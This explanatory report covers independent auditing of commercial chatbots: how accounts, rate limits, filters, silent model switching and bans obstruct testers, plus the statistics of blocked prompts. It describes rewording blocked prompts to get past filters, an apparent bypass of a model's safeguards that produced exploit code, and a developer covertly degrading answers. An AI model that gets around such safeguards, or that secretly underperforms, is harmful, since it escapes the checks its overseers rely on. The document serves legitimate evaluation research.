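# Why independent testing of AI systems often means bypassing access restrictions, and how account bans and blocked inputs limit it

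## What independent testers do and what stands in their way

Independent testers of AI check products made by companies they do not work for. Academics, journalists and nonprofit groups question chatbots such as ChatGPT and look for bias, false or dangerous answers, leaked personal data and other faults. The companies restrict use of these products with accounts, usage caps, filters and bans, mainly to stop abuse. The same restrictions apply to testers, who have to decide whether to stop there or find a way around them.

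Much independent testing is undramatic. In *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms*, Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke (2025) tested whether Rufus, the shopping assistant in Amazon's app, serves people equally well whatever kind of English they write. They used rule-based software to rewrite Amazon's published sample questions in African American, Appalachian, Chicano, Indian and Singaporean English. Then, in stages, they removed capitals and punctuation and added typos. They entered the resulting 720 prompts by hand from a new account, clearing the chat history each time. On the page for a jacket, Rufus answered "is this jacket machine washable?" with the fabric and care instructions, but answered "this here jacket machine washable?" with links to other jackets. Overall, the answers were worse for the minoritized dialects, and typos widened the gap.

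### The terms

The Rufus test found that the product worked less well for some customers, but it involved no break-in and revealed no security flaw. AI trustworthiness research includes this kind of work. It tests AI systems for bias, harmful or false output, privacy leaks, copyright infringement and similar failures, whether or not they are security flaws. The term entered the legal debate, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024), after a petitioner, Jonathan Weiss, asked for legal permission to study bias in AI models. Industry groups and academics then widened the request to other harmful outputs, and replaced their first term for the field, "alignment", with "trustworthiness" because more people used it and it covered more.

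Security research is narrower. It looks for ways into a system, such as a flaw that lets a stranger read someone else's account. The difference matters because companies were quicker to protect security researchers. In a March 2024 post for the Knight First Amendment Institute, a group of researchers pointed out that OpenAI, Google and Meta paid outsiders who reported security flaws and promised them some legal protection. Those promises mostly did not cover research on bias or harmful answers, though OpenAI had begun to extend its protection to such work.

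HackerOne, which connects firms with outside testers, defines good faith in its *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement* as testing to find or correct a flaw or an unintended outcome, in a way designed to avoid harm, with the results used mainly to make the system or its users safer. Someone who withholds findings until the company pays may fall outside the definition, and so may someone who copies the system to build a rival product. A tester can act in good faith and still break a company's rules, which is how most disputes in this field start.

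Red teaming comes from security, where a red team is a group authorized to play the attacker against its own organization. The AI field uses the term more loosely, for deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) applies it to outsiders testing released products, with or without the company's consent. The Rufus test was not red teaming, because it used questions any shopper might ask. Red teamers ask for what the company forbids, so they run into filters early. An ordinary auditor may never trip a filter and is more likely to hit the limits on how much one account can do.

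Companies also invite outside experts to test a model before release. Longpre and colleagues consider this useful, but the company chooses the testers, which can create conflicts of interest. Longpre and colleagues also list problems that uninvited testers found after release, including weaknesses in languages with little training data.

### One prompt, from login to account review

Suppose a tester wants to know whether a chatbot gives a frightened teenager and a nurse the same advice about a dangerous dose of a painkiller. The question passes through many layers of software before an answer comes back.

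The tester first has to log in. Opening an account means accepting the terms of service, which are a contract, and the usage policy, which lists permitted and forbidden uses. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, also asks for a phone number at this stage and says this is to prevent spam and abuse. Some products can be used without a login. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026), an audit of product recommendations, used logged-out sessions of ChatGPT and Gemini.

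The next restriction is the rate limit, which caps how many requests an account may send in a given time. It keeps one user from overloading the service and slows down anyone running a script. A tester who asks two thousand questions about painkillers, rather than two, might reach it.

An input filter then checks the prompt before it reaches the model. The Copyright Office describes filters ranging from simple keyword checks to a second language model that outputs yes or no on whether the prompt would lead the first one to break the rules. OpenAI (2025) describes classifiers, programs that sort content into permitted and forbidden, that check text, images and audio in real time. OpenAI also uses blocklists from the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, to catch child sexual abuse material. At this stage, a filter for talk of self-harm might block the teenager's version of the question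 and let the nurse's through.

If the prompt passes, the system combines it with hidden instructions from the company, often called a system prompt. These steer the model's behavior, for instance by telling it to be helpful and avoid harmful replies. The model reads both and either answers or declines. A refusal at this stage comes from training, in which developers adjust the model to turn down certain requests.

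The reasons for such training have grown more serious. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, released in September, rates the model as able, with the right tools and access, to find unknown security flaws and develop ways to exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI therefore strengthened its protections against harmful cyber actions. A company with such a model has good reason to block some requests, even from honest users.

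An output filter may still block the finished answer. Claude's users sometimes see an error message that a content filter has blocked the output. On its help pages, Anthropic links most of these errors to its efforts to stop people from using Claude to replicate existing material.

After a model answers, the company can log the exchange and look for patterns that no single prompt reveals, such as a user trying one forbidden request after another. Red-team prompts can look very much like attacks in these logs. According to Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025), the company may warn the user, suspend the account or ban it if staff learn of a violation, and the user can appeal a ban.

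Account rules, rate limits, filters and bans are access restrictions. A refusal is slightly different because it is part of the model's own behavior, which a tester may want to measure. But Longpre and colleagues complain that when a closed system withholds an answer, outsiders often cannot tell whether a filter caught the prompt, the model declined or the interface cut the reply short.

### Why outsiders test the product itself

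A researcher can avoid nearly all of these obstacles by using an open-weight model, one whose files anyone can download and run, because no company can then close an account or cap the number of questions. Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026), in *Lost in Translation*, used such models to study a question similar to the one about Rufus. They built 190,911 variants of real users' writing requests, varying the fluency of the English, and ran them on 34 open-weight models. The quality of the answers differed substantially between the least and most fluent prompts, to the disadvantage of non-native writers.

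But Rufus runs on Amazon's own model, which outsiders cannot download. A deployed system also includes the accounts, filters, hidden instructions and interface through which the public reaches the model. Test results can change with the way a tester reaches a system, even within one company's products. Many researchers use the API, which lets their own software send prompts without going through the chat page. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) sent identical questions through both the API and the chat interface to seven systems from the ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini families. Accuracy was 3.4 percentage points higher on average through the API.

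The average does not show that some model rankings reversed between the API and the chat page. On a test of social bias, GPT 5.4 Thinking scored better than GPT 5.3 Instant through the API (92.8 to 91.5 percent) but worse on the chat page (90.8 to 93.9 percent), so a buyer looking for the less biased model would have chosen differently depending on the route. Wang and colleagues tried to close the accuracy gap by adding publicly circulated versions of the hidden instructions and by varying the API's settings, but neither worked reliably. They could not confirm that both routes used the same version of each model, so some of the gap may come from the model and not from the layers around it. That uncertainty is another reason to test the chat page when studying what the public gets.

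A tester also cannot measure through the API and apply a standard correction, because the difference between the API and the chat page varies by model. Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, ran 56 conversations of 20 turns each, in which a simulated user raised delusional, conspiratorial or pseudo-scientific ideas. ChatGPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behavior, weighted by severity, through the API as on the chat page. With ChatGPT-5 the difference was smaller, and the chat page showed more harmful behavior. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026), a study of flattery and undue agreement, also found differences in both directions. Three of four models were more sycophantic on the chat page, yet DeepSeek's rate of moral sycophancy was 43.0 percent there and 82.3 percent through the API.

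Some features exist in the product but not in its API. *FORGETMENOT* (2026), a privacy audit of five commercial AI agents, used their web pages because the APIs lacked long-term memory, which the audit was testing. In *Testing the Black Box*, Gorijavolu, Madapati and colleagues (2026) wanted to see whether health chatbots answer people differently depending on their location, beliefs and social position. An API might leave out the account history and browsing context that could produce such differences. But terms of service, rate limits and bot detection hindered testing through the browser at scale, and the team concluded that no reliable method of independent evaluation yet existed for these products.

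### Bypass and circumvention

Bypassing an access restriction means getting around it, whether or not a law forbids doing so. Circumvention is a much narrower, legal term. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a 1998 US law, forbids circumventing a technological measure that controls access to a copyrighted work.

If a filter blocks a tester's question, the tester may reword it and ask again. That is a bypass, but the new prompt still goes through the same filter, and the Copyright Office did not regard such rewording as circumvention on the evidence it had in 2024. A tester who has lost an account may open a second one. This can breach the company's terms, but the login system still receives valid credentials. Breaking the password system to get in without valid credentials, however, could be circumvention as well as an offense under other laws. The Copyright Office saw no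 sign that good-faith researchers meant to do that.

### The case for bypassing, and two doubts

Academic researchers told the Copyright Office that to assess the safety and trustworthiness of AI models they must "often bypass these measures". This is clearly true for some questions, since nobody can learn how well a filter holds up against a determined user without trying to get past it. It is harder to say how often researchers need the bypass rather than merely find it convenient.

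Testers do a good deal of sound work through chatbots' ordinary user interfaces, but this limits its scale. Harvey and colleagues entered their 720 prompts into Rufus by hand. Kirgis and colleagues used ordinary paid ChatGPT accounts, with research assistants copying each message across. Wang and colleagues automated their chat-page tests and spread them over eleven accounts, but kept to 150 queries in any three hours and paused for two hours whenever they hit a rate limit. They also warned that the platforms' terms may restrict browser automation. Harvey and colleagues discuss scaling up by building a copy of the chatbot from its hidden instructions and a publicly available model. However, the copy may not behave like the original, and extracting the instructions may itself require adversarial prompts.

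The other doubt is that a block can itself be the finding. *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2024) tested three models by putting short invented biographies before factual questions. Claude 3 Opus refused almost 11 percent of questions when the biography described a foreign user with little education, against 3.61 percent when there was no biography. If the researchers had reworded each question until the model answered, they would have missed this difference. *Lost in Moderation* (2025) studies the filters themselves, comparing five commercial moderation services to find where their hate speech filtering blocks too much and where it blocks too little.

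Researchers can count refusals this way without bypassing any restrictions. But the count doesn't show what the system would have written if it had answered, and a user who finds the right wording will see that answer even if no researcher has.

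## Blocked inputs and withheld outputs

To interpret a withheld answer, a tester needs to know which layer withheld it. A refusal by the model is evidence of how the model behaves, but if a keyword filter stops the prompt, the model never receives it and the tester has tested only the filter's word list.

### How each layer blocks

The simplest input filter blocks any prompt that contains a word or phrase on a list. Such a filter is cheap to run, and a company can add to the list within minutes. But the filter ignores context, so it blocks a nurse asking about an overdose as well as a person planning one if both use a listed word. It also misses prompts that express the same idea in words that aren't on the list.

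A classifier scores the whole request by how closely it resembles forbidden ones. The company sets a threshold, and the system blocks any request that scores above it. Lowering the threshold blocks more harmful requests, but also more harmless ones. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the company's staff build such a filter. They write rules about allowed and forbidden content, produce training examples from the rules and train a small model on the examples.

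Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests that it believes are harmless. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), this "safety margin" was much larger for Claude Fable 5, released on June 9, 2026, than for any earlier model. Fable shares its underlying model with Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic gives only to selected organizations because the model can find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. The margin limits the damage from small gaps in the filter, because a request that gets through one will usually be harmless anyway.

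According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, these classifiers review everything the model reads, including files, web search results and the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations. Text the tester never typed can therefore trigger a block. Two testers may send the same sentence and get different results because one account has stored memories, or because a web search returned a different page.

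A model given hidden safety instructions still replies, but more cautiously, for instance by suggesting a helpline when a user mentions self-harm. Outside testers can't tell whether the model itself is cautious or is following cautious instructions, which the company can rewrite overnight without retraining the model.

Training makes a refusal likely but not certain, because chatbots generate text partly at random. A chatbot may refuse a prompt once and answer it the next time, so a tester who sends each prompt only once can easily misjudge how consistently the chatbot refuses it.

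Some filters check the answer while the model is still writing it. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a guide for developers, warns that a refusal can arrive after part of the answer has appeared, and advises developers to discard the fragment. An auditor may want to keep it, because it could show that the user saw the dangerous part of the answer before the filter acted.

After a cut-off, refusals generally continue until the developer removes or rephrases the turn that caused the block, or clears the history, according to Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*. A 20-turn test, like the one in Kirgis and colleagues' study of delusions, could lose everything after the first block.

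### What a complete answer leaves out

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary and then picks one. Chat pages show only the chosen token. Only some APIs also return probabilities, and only for a few of the most likely tokens.

Withholding a model's word probabilities can greatly increase the number of requests a bias test needs. Suppose a model continues a sentence about a surgeon with "he" 70 percent of the time and "she" 30 percent. A tester with access to the probabilities can get both numbers from one request. A tester who gets only words has to repeat the request about 900 times and count the results to come within three percentage points of the true figure with 95 percent confidence. For 200 occupations that is 180,000 requests, enough to run into most rate limits. Companies have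 a reason to withhold the probabilities, because they make it easier for a rival to train a copy of the model.

Developers also hide the intermediate reasoning steps that many recent models write out before answering, showing users only a summary or nothing. These steps could help a tester find out things such as whether a model considered an applicant's nationality when ranking job applications. They are imperfect evidence, because they do not always match the process that produced the answer.

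In September 2024 OpenAI began warning people who asked about the hidden steps of its first reasoning model. Futurism quoted emails that accused users of "attempting to circumvent safeguards" and threatened them with loss of access to the model. The trigger seems to have been crude. PC Gamer reported that one user blamed the phrase "reasoning trace", and that Riley Goodside, a prompt engineer at the data company Scale AI, got a warning after telling the model *not* to discuss its reasoning trace. PC Gamer took this as good evidence that OpenAI had banned certain phrases regardless of context, though a classifier that gave the phrase a lot of weight would have produced the same warnings, and the evidence is a handful of social media posts. OpenAI said it hid the steps for reasons of user experience and competitive advantage, and to keep the option of monitoring the reasoning itself.

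Anyone can read the raw reasoning of gpt-oss, OpenAI's family of open-weight models, but OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* rules out the same access to the models it hosts "for the time being". Researchers can therefore study raw reasoning in gpt-oss but have to guess how far the results apply to ChatGPT.

Asking a recent Anthropic model to reproduce its internal reasoning can trigger a filter designed to block such requests. Developers can request a summary instead. Anthropic charges for these blocked requests, which it says disrupts large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards. It reports few false alarms in this category, but its list of common triggers includes a scratchpad section that the model fills in before answering, a device researchers have long used in ordinary experiments.

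### Changes nobody announces

A result can also go out of date without anyone outside the company knowing. Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues gave an early demonstration in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023). They studied Perspective, a commercial tool that scores text for rudeness and abuse, which many researchers used to grade language models. In February 2023 they rescored about 100,000 prompts whose published scores dated from before September 2020, and the number rated toxic fell from 21,744 to 11,676.

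Pozzobon and colleagues then rescored the answers behind HELM, a public ranking of 37 language models that had been running for only about six months. On its main toxicity measure, 13 models got a different score and 24 changed rank. One OpenAI model rose from 35th place to 23rd, even though its answers hadn't changed.

In this case, the measuring tool had changed. A chatbot being tested can change too, and once the company withdraws the old version, nobody outside the company can run it again. Pozzobon and colleagues asked companies to number their versions and announce updates. They advised researchers to publish the model's answers with the date of scoring. They also advised people who maintain rankings to keep a fixed set of texts and rescore it each time they add a model.

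### When a different model answers

Companies sometimes pass a prompt to a different model from the one the user selected. In September 2025 OpenAI was testing a system that did this in ChatGPT when a conversation turned to sensitive or emotional subjects. Nick Turley, head of ChatGPT, said that the switch applied to single messages and that ChatGPT would name the active model when asked (reproduced in Willison, 2025). According to The Decoder, the switch was obvious only to users who asked. Someone testing advice for distressed teenagers could have sent a hundred messages meant for one model and unknowingly scored responses from two.

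OpenAI did something similar in early 2026 with GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes classifiers that sent suspicious security work to the less capable GPT-5.2. API logs showed which model had answered, but at first only a test version of one program notified users of the switch. The other programs were due to follow within days. The checks also worked largely at the account level, so a security tester's earlier questions could affect which model answered later ones.

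Anthropic at first went further with Fable 5. It openly sent most blocked requests about hacking or biology to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Fable 5 would still answer requests about building advanced AI models, but Anthropic deliberately made those answers worse without telling the user when this happened. It disclosed the measure in one paragraph of the 319-page safety document it published at launch. According to *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026), the company expected the measure to affect about 0.03 percent of traffic and defended it as a way to avoid helping the people most willing to break its terms.

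Hidden weakening is worse for a tester than a block. The tester can see and count blocks, but a weakened answer looks like the normal work of a less able model and gets averaged in with the other results. The 0.03 percent figure also understates the problem for people who study how AI models work, because they would send far more than their share of such requests.

Critics objected within hours. Nathan Lambert, an open-model researcher, called it "appalling" to lose access for his work in this way. Jeremy Howard, head of the nonprofit research group Fast AI, pointed out that Anthropic would keep using its best model for AI research while sabotaging others who tried to do the same. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reported that critics also feared academics could no longer benchmark the model.

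On June 10, the day after the launch, Anthropic apologized, said it had made "the wrong tradeoff", and promised to send these requests openly to Opus 4.8 like the others. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude*, welcomed the change but wanted Anthropic to drop the whole category of refusals. Anthropic has kept these refusals for what it calls a narrow set of development tasks.

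Even when a switch between models is disclosed, it can mislead a careless tester. If Anthropic's filter stops Fable partway through an answer that is appearing on screen, the second model continues from the words already written, so one answer comes from two models. If the software waits for the whole answer before showing it, the second model starts afresh. For about an hour afterwards, later requests in the same conversation may go straight to the second model with no marker in the text, although the response does record which model answered. Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026) warn developers in *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* that statistics grouped by the requested model will be wrong whenever a switch occurs.

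### Working out which layer acted

Developers who use Anthropic's API get more information than most about why a request was refused. Bricken and colleagues explain that a classifier's block and the model's own refusal both return the stop reason "refusal", but a separate field names the classifier's subject, such as cybersecurity or biology. This field identifies the cause in many cases, but it can be empty, which leaves the cause unclear. A model may also decline in ordinary sentences, and a script that checks only for the refusal code will count that as an answer.

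Another gap is that OpenAI's error codes don't always distinguish revoked access from a single blocked request. According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, the code "cyber_policy" appears when OpenAI has temporarily revoked access after suspicious activity, but customers whose data OpenAI does not retain may also get it for a single suspicious request. If such a customer loses access at midnight during an overnight test, every harmless prompt after that will return the code, as if a filter had blocked it. This could happen to an honest tester, because OpenAI acknowledges that its checks may occasionally flag legitimate security research.

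Someone testing through a chat page may have little besides the message on the screen to show whether a filter or the model refused a request. A reply that arrives almost instantly, in exactly the same words each time, probably came from a filter, while a refusal that varies in wording and mentions details of the question probably came from the model. These guesses are reasonable, but they are a weak basis for a published error rate.

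### What 1,000 test prompts can show

Suppose a tester sends 1,000 prompts designed to draw out harmful answers. An input filter blocks 300 of them before they reach the model. The model responds to the other 700, and 14 of its answers are harmful. The tester can report three different rates.

| Rate | Calculation | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4% | 14 of 1,000 | How often does the product give a harmful answer to these exact prompts? |
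| 2% | 14 of 700 | When a prompt gets past the filter, how often is the answer harmful? |
| 1.4% to 31.4% | 14 to 314 of 1,000 | How often would the model give a harmful answer with no filter in front of it? |

The range in the last row comes from the 300 missing answers. The total is 14 if all of them would have been harmless and 314 if all would have been harmful. The 2 percent rate of harmful answers among the others is a poor estimate for the missing ones, because a filter that works at all blocks the more dangerous prompts. The rate is also a poor way to compare products, since each filter leaves a different set of prompts for its model to answer.

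Testing more prompts would not narrow the gap between 1.4 and 31.4 percent if the filter still blocked three in ten. It would only reduce the sampling error in the 2 percent figure. That error alone gives a range of about 1.2 to 3.3 percent.

Knowing which layer blocked each prompt can lower the upper limit. If the tester could establish that 100 of the 300 blocks were refusals by the model, those 100 would count as known harmless responses, and the limit would fall from 31.4 to 21.4 percent without any new prompts.

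### Why testers reword

The 1.4 percent applies only to those 1,000 wordings. Filters can react very differently to requests that mean nearly the same thing, and they change over time. Understanding AI found that the question "What is protein?" made Fable hand over to a weaker model the day after its launch. Soon afterwards, the same question got a normal answer. A tester who tried one question about nutrition that day would have concluded that Fable could not discuss the subject.

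A test that stops at the first blocked input measures protection only against people who give up after one refusal, and people who mean harm will keep trying. If each new wording had an independent 5 percent chance of getting through, someone who tried 20 wordings would have a 64 percent chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, however, and the company may ban the account before the twentieth.

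For the launch of Fable, Anthropic tested its own filters with an automated attacker that could take up to 400 turns and go back and start again whenever a filter stopped it. An outside partner tried 30 publicly known bypass techniques on single harmful requests about cyberattacks, and Fable complied with none. In a paid contest, outsiders spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a technique that worked across a wide range of harmful requests. The UK's AI Security Institute made some progress toward one in a brief test. These results are much better evidence of safety than a count of how many first attempts were refused would be.

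Rewording blocked prompts also changes what the test measures. Suppose the tester rewrites the 300 blocked prompts, 100 of the new versions get through, and 20 of those produce harm. Now 34 of the 1,000 questions, or 3.4 percent, have led to a harmful answer. That is a fair estimate of the rate for a user willing to try a second time. It does not narrow the range for the model's own rate on the original prompts, because the model might have refused the original wording. To narrow that range, the tester needs access to the model without its filter, which only the company can provide if the model is closed.

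Bias tests trigger filters because of their vocabulary. To find out whether a chatbot rebuts hateful claims about two groups equally well, a tester has to include the claims in the prompts. Suppose the tester writes 200 pairs of prompts that differ only in the group they name, and the filter blocks 60 prompts about one group and 20 about the other. The imbalance shows that the filter treats the two groups differently, but at most 140 complete pairs remain for comparing the chatbot's answers, and they are probably the milder ones. Softer language would get more prompts through, but the test would then measure how the chatbot handles softer claims.

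Health research on Fable had this problem on a larger scale. At launch, Anthropic blocked Fable from answering almost all biology questions and sent them to a weaker model. It knew this would frustrate legitimate users but judged that misuse could be catastrophic. An update on August 7 cut the number of biology questions sent to the weaker model by about 85 percent in Anthropic's own tests, so users could expect far fewer switches when they asked about symptoms or lab results. An audit of Fable's health advice in July would therefore have scored mostly the weaker model's answers, while a repeat in September would have scored mostly Fable's.

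At launch, Anthropic reported that the safeguards were triggered in fewer than 5 percent of sessions. That figure is an average across everyone who used Fable for any purpose, so it doesn't show how often the safeguards affect particular kinds of work. Anthropic advises people doing even routine security work to expect frequent switches.

### What a bypass can reveal

In June 2026, it mattered a great deal how dangerous some blocked answers were. Researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw. On June 12, after learning of their report, the US government put export controls on Fable and Mythos that barred foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic could not check nationalities quickly enough, so it shut off both models for everyone.

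Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. It reported that several weaker models found the same flaws, and that every model it tried, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. It concluded that the Amazon researchers had reached only the safety margin, where the filter blocks routine defensive work as a precaution.

Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but it was not the only one to reach it. The security expert Katie Moussouris, who read the report at Anthropic's request and said she was not paid, told The Atlantic that Fable had worked as intended. Willison (2026) quotes her account, in which Fable refused one defensive request about some insecure code and complied with another that was worded differently. Scientific American's *The U.S. restricted Anthropic's powerful Fable model* reported that other security experts warned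 the government's restriction could backfire.

The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable returned the next day with a new classifier. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99 percent of cases, but admits that it also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. People outside Anthropic needed the bypass to see the blocked answers, and they had to compare those answers with what weaker models already provided to show how little extra help Fable had given.

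### When the block is the right result

Companies can fairly reply that the filter is part of the product. If a test measures what happens to someone who asks once, in ordinary words, the tester should record the block as the result and not try to get around it. A parent who asks about a child's fever and gets an error message has no answer, whatever the model might have written. Studies of who gets refused, such as Poole-Dayan and colleagues' comparison of invented users, should treat blocks the same way.

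Checking a repair is another such case. To verify that Anthropic's new classifier stops the Amazon technique, a tester would repeat that technique and count how often it is blocked, because testing a different technique would not show whether the repair worked.

Recording that an input was blocked is not enough when a test concerns persistent users, the content of the withheld answer, or people who reach the same model through other filters. Mythos 5 is the same model as Fable 5 with some safeguards removed, so a high block rate on Fable is little evidence of what Mythos users would get in the areas those safeguards covered. To cover both casual and persistent users, a tester can send every prompt once as written, record the result, and report any rewording separately with the number of attempts.

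## Account rules, rate limits and test accounts

A tester needs an account, and often several, to send every prompt as written and repeat some of them many times. Longpre and colleagues point out that requiring accounts gives AI companies more control over who studies their products than earlier online services had. Anyone could study a search engine without logging in, and many social media posts are public, but the leading chatbots required an account and only the user saw the answers. Some chatbots now work without a login, which loosens that control slightly, though Google keeps some Gemini features for people who sign in.

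Account rules have ordinary purposes, such as keeping out spammers, children and rivals who want to copy the model. But a careful test can break several of these rules even if none of its prompts are harmful.

### What an account holder agrees to

OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) took effect on January 1, and ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, found the same text in place in October. Users must be at least 13, have a parent's permission if under 18, and give "accurate and complete information" when registering. They may not share a login, use the service in a country under a US embargo, "programmatically extract data or Output", or get around rate limits. The terms don't limit how many accounts one person may hold. OpenAI's *Business Terms*, which cover companies and developers, also require accurate details and forbid sharing a login.

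Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) set the minimum age at 18 and limit use to supported countries and regions. They forbid automated access, "through a bot, script, or otherwise," unless the user has an API key or Anthropic's explicit permission.

The most detailed rule on multiple accounts is in the version of Anthropic's *Usage Policy* that took effect on November 12, 2026. Users may not "create multiple accounts, to avoid detection, circumvent product guardrails" or send similar prompts that otherwise break the policy. Using two accounts to ask ordinary questions about a child's fever doesn't obviously fall under this rule, but using software to open the accounts breaks the policy, whatever the purpose.

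The European version of Google's terms (Google, 2024) treats "creating fake accounts" as deceptive use and forbids "hiding or misrepresenting who you are in order to violate these terms". ConductAtlas' *Prohibited Conduct and Acceptable Use* shows that the ban on fake accounts was still in place on July 30, 2026. The clause doesn't define a fake account, so it is unclear whether an account counts as fake if a real researcher opens it under an invented name. A tester can't avoid the terms by logging out, because since April 2026 the terms have expressly covered people who are not signed in.

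Character.AI is a companion service where users chat with invented characters. Its terms, as ConductAtlas recorded them in May 2026, require "accurate and complete information about yourself". They bar children under 13, or under 16 in the UK and the European Economic Area.

Users can easily enter a false birth date, and companies have started to check their ages. Since July 2026 Anthropic has reserved the right to ask its consumer users to verify their age or identity. According to ConductAtlas, the methods include a government identity document and a photo or video of the user's face. Techzine reports that business and API customers are exempt, and suggests that one motive may be to stop foreign competitors from copying Claude through shared accounts. Replika, another companion service, checks ages by selfie or identity document. It says it receives only an age band and the time of the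 check, never the image.

### Why a sound test can break these rules

Suppose a tester wants to know whether a chatbot gives the same advice about a rent dispute to a user with a Polish name and a user with an English one. The easy method is to put the name in the prompt, much as Poole-Dayan and colleagues did with their invented biographies. One truthful account is enough for this, but it measures only how the model reacts to what the user has just said. A chatbot may also draw on the account name, saved memories and months of earlier conversations. To test their effect, the tester needs accounts that differ in these ways, and an account under an invented name breaks the rule requiring accurate information.

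Using real volunteers can avoid part of the problem, since the details on a Polish user's account are true. Volunteers have to type the prompts themselves, because OpenAI and Anthropic both forbid lending an account to someone else. Their chat histories also differ. If one has asked the chatbot about law for a year and another about football, the tester can't separate the effect of the name from the effect of the history.

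An account's history can affect test results even when the tester studies only one kind of user. If the chatbot remembers earlier conversations, its answer to the fiftieth question may depend on the first 49. Clearing the visible history helps, but outsiders can't confirm that this also resets account-level safety checks like those OpenAI used with GPT-5.3-Codex.

A clean comparison of two personas therefore requires several new accounts for each. Companies often test new features on some of their users. If the tester has only one account per persona and one account gets a new feature, the feature's effect will look like unequal treatment of the personas. With ten accounts, five assigned at random to each persona, the tester can see how much results vary between accounts with the same persona.

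Protections for children are harder to test without lying about age. According to terms that ConductAtlas recorded in May 2026, Character.AI serves users under 18 a different version of its language model, which is meant to make sensitive or suggestive content less likely. Google withholds some Gemini features from accounts that parents supervise. An adult tester who types "I'm 14" into an adult account learns how the chatbot reacts to that claim, but doesn't get the version for registered teenagers. To get that version, the tester has to register with a false birth date.

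The available features also depend on location. Google doesn't offer Gemini on supervised accounts in the UK, Switzerland or the European Economic Area, so a researcher in Berlin can't see from there what an American ten-year-old would get. The researcher could disguise their location, but a colleague in Chicago could run the same test without doing so. Bypassing location restrictions is therefore mostly a convenience when comparing supported countries. It matters more when studying people in a country the company doesn't serve, who may be using the chatbot anyway.

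### Two audits with invented teenagers

In August 2025 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, published *Fake Friend*, an audit of ChatGPT. Its researchers opened accounts for three invented 13-year-olds and asked about self-harm, eating disorders and drugs. ChatGPT often gave warnings but also gave dangerous advice, and when it refused, it often answered once the researchers gave an innocent-sounding reason for asking. The group then sent its 60 prompts through OpenAI's API 20 times each and judged 53 percent of the 1,200 answers harmful. OpenAI did not address the findings directly but said it was still working on how ChatGPT recognizes and responds to sensitive situations.

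The 53 percent figure that made the headlines doesn't measure what a registered 13-year-old would get. The API requests did not come from the teenagers' accounts, so any protection tied to a user's registered age was missing. The conversations in the three accounts are better evidence about that protection, though there were far too few to estimate a rate. The group needed the false birth dates for this smaller but more relevant part of its audit.

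ParentsTogether Action and the Heat Initiative, two American child-safety groups, published an audit of Character.AI the next month. Adults using accounts registered to children spent 50 hours talking to its characters and counted 669 harmful interactions, about one every four and a half minutes. The largest category was grooming and sexual exploitation. Character.AI said it could not comment on the test design because the groups had not consulted it before publication.

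That count is alarming, but it can't show whether the version for minors was any safer than the version for adults. To find out, testers would have to hold the same conversations from adult accounts and have someone score both sets without knowing which account type each conversation came from.

Nobody can now repeat the Character.AI audit in its original form. In October 2025, after several lawsuits accused it of endangering children, the company announced that it would end open-ended chats for users under 18 by November 25 and introduce age checks, as Fortune (2025) reported. An account registered to a 14-year-old should no longer reach the chats, so a new audit should mainly test whether a real 14-year-old can get in as an adult. An adult tester can't easily test this, because a system that checks the tester's face and lets them in has worked correctly. A proper test needs either the company's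 help or teenage testers, with their parents' consent and an ethics review.

### How many trials a rare failure takes

Both audits looked for failures that turned out to be common, but testers need far more prompts to show that a failure is rare. If a chatbot handles a million conversations about medicines a day and gives dangerous advice in 1 of every 10,000, that is still 100 conversations a day with dangerous advice.

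Suppose the chatbot fails with probability *p* on each trial and the trials are independent. The chance of no failures in *n* trials is then (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95 percent upper limit is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5 percent, because seeing no failures would be even less likely at any higher failure rate. Solving for *p* gives approximately 3/*n*, since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3.

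| Trials with no failures | Upper limit on the failure rate | Time at 1,000 trials a day |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | About 7 hours |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 3 days |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 30 days |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 300 days |

Even with no failures, a tester needs about 30,000 trials to support the claim that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000. If one failure occurs, the tester needs about 47,000. If the company closes the account after 2,000 trials without a failure, the tester can say only that the rate is probably below 1 in 667.

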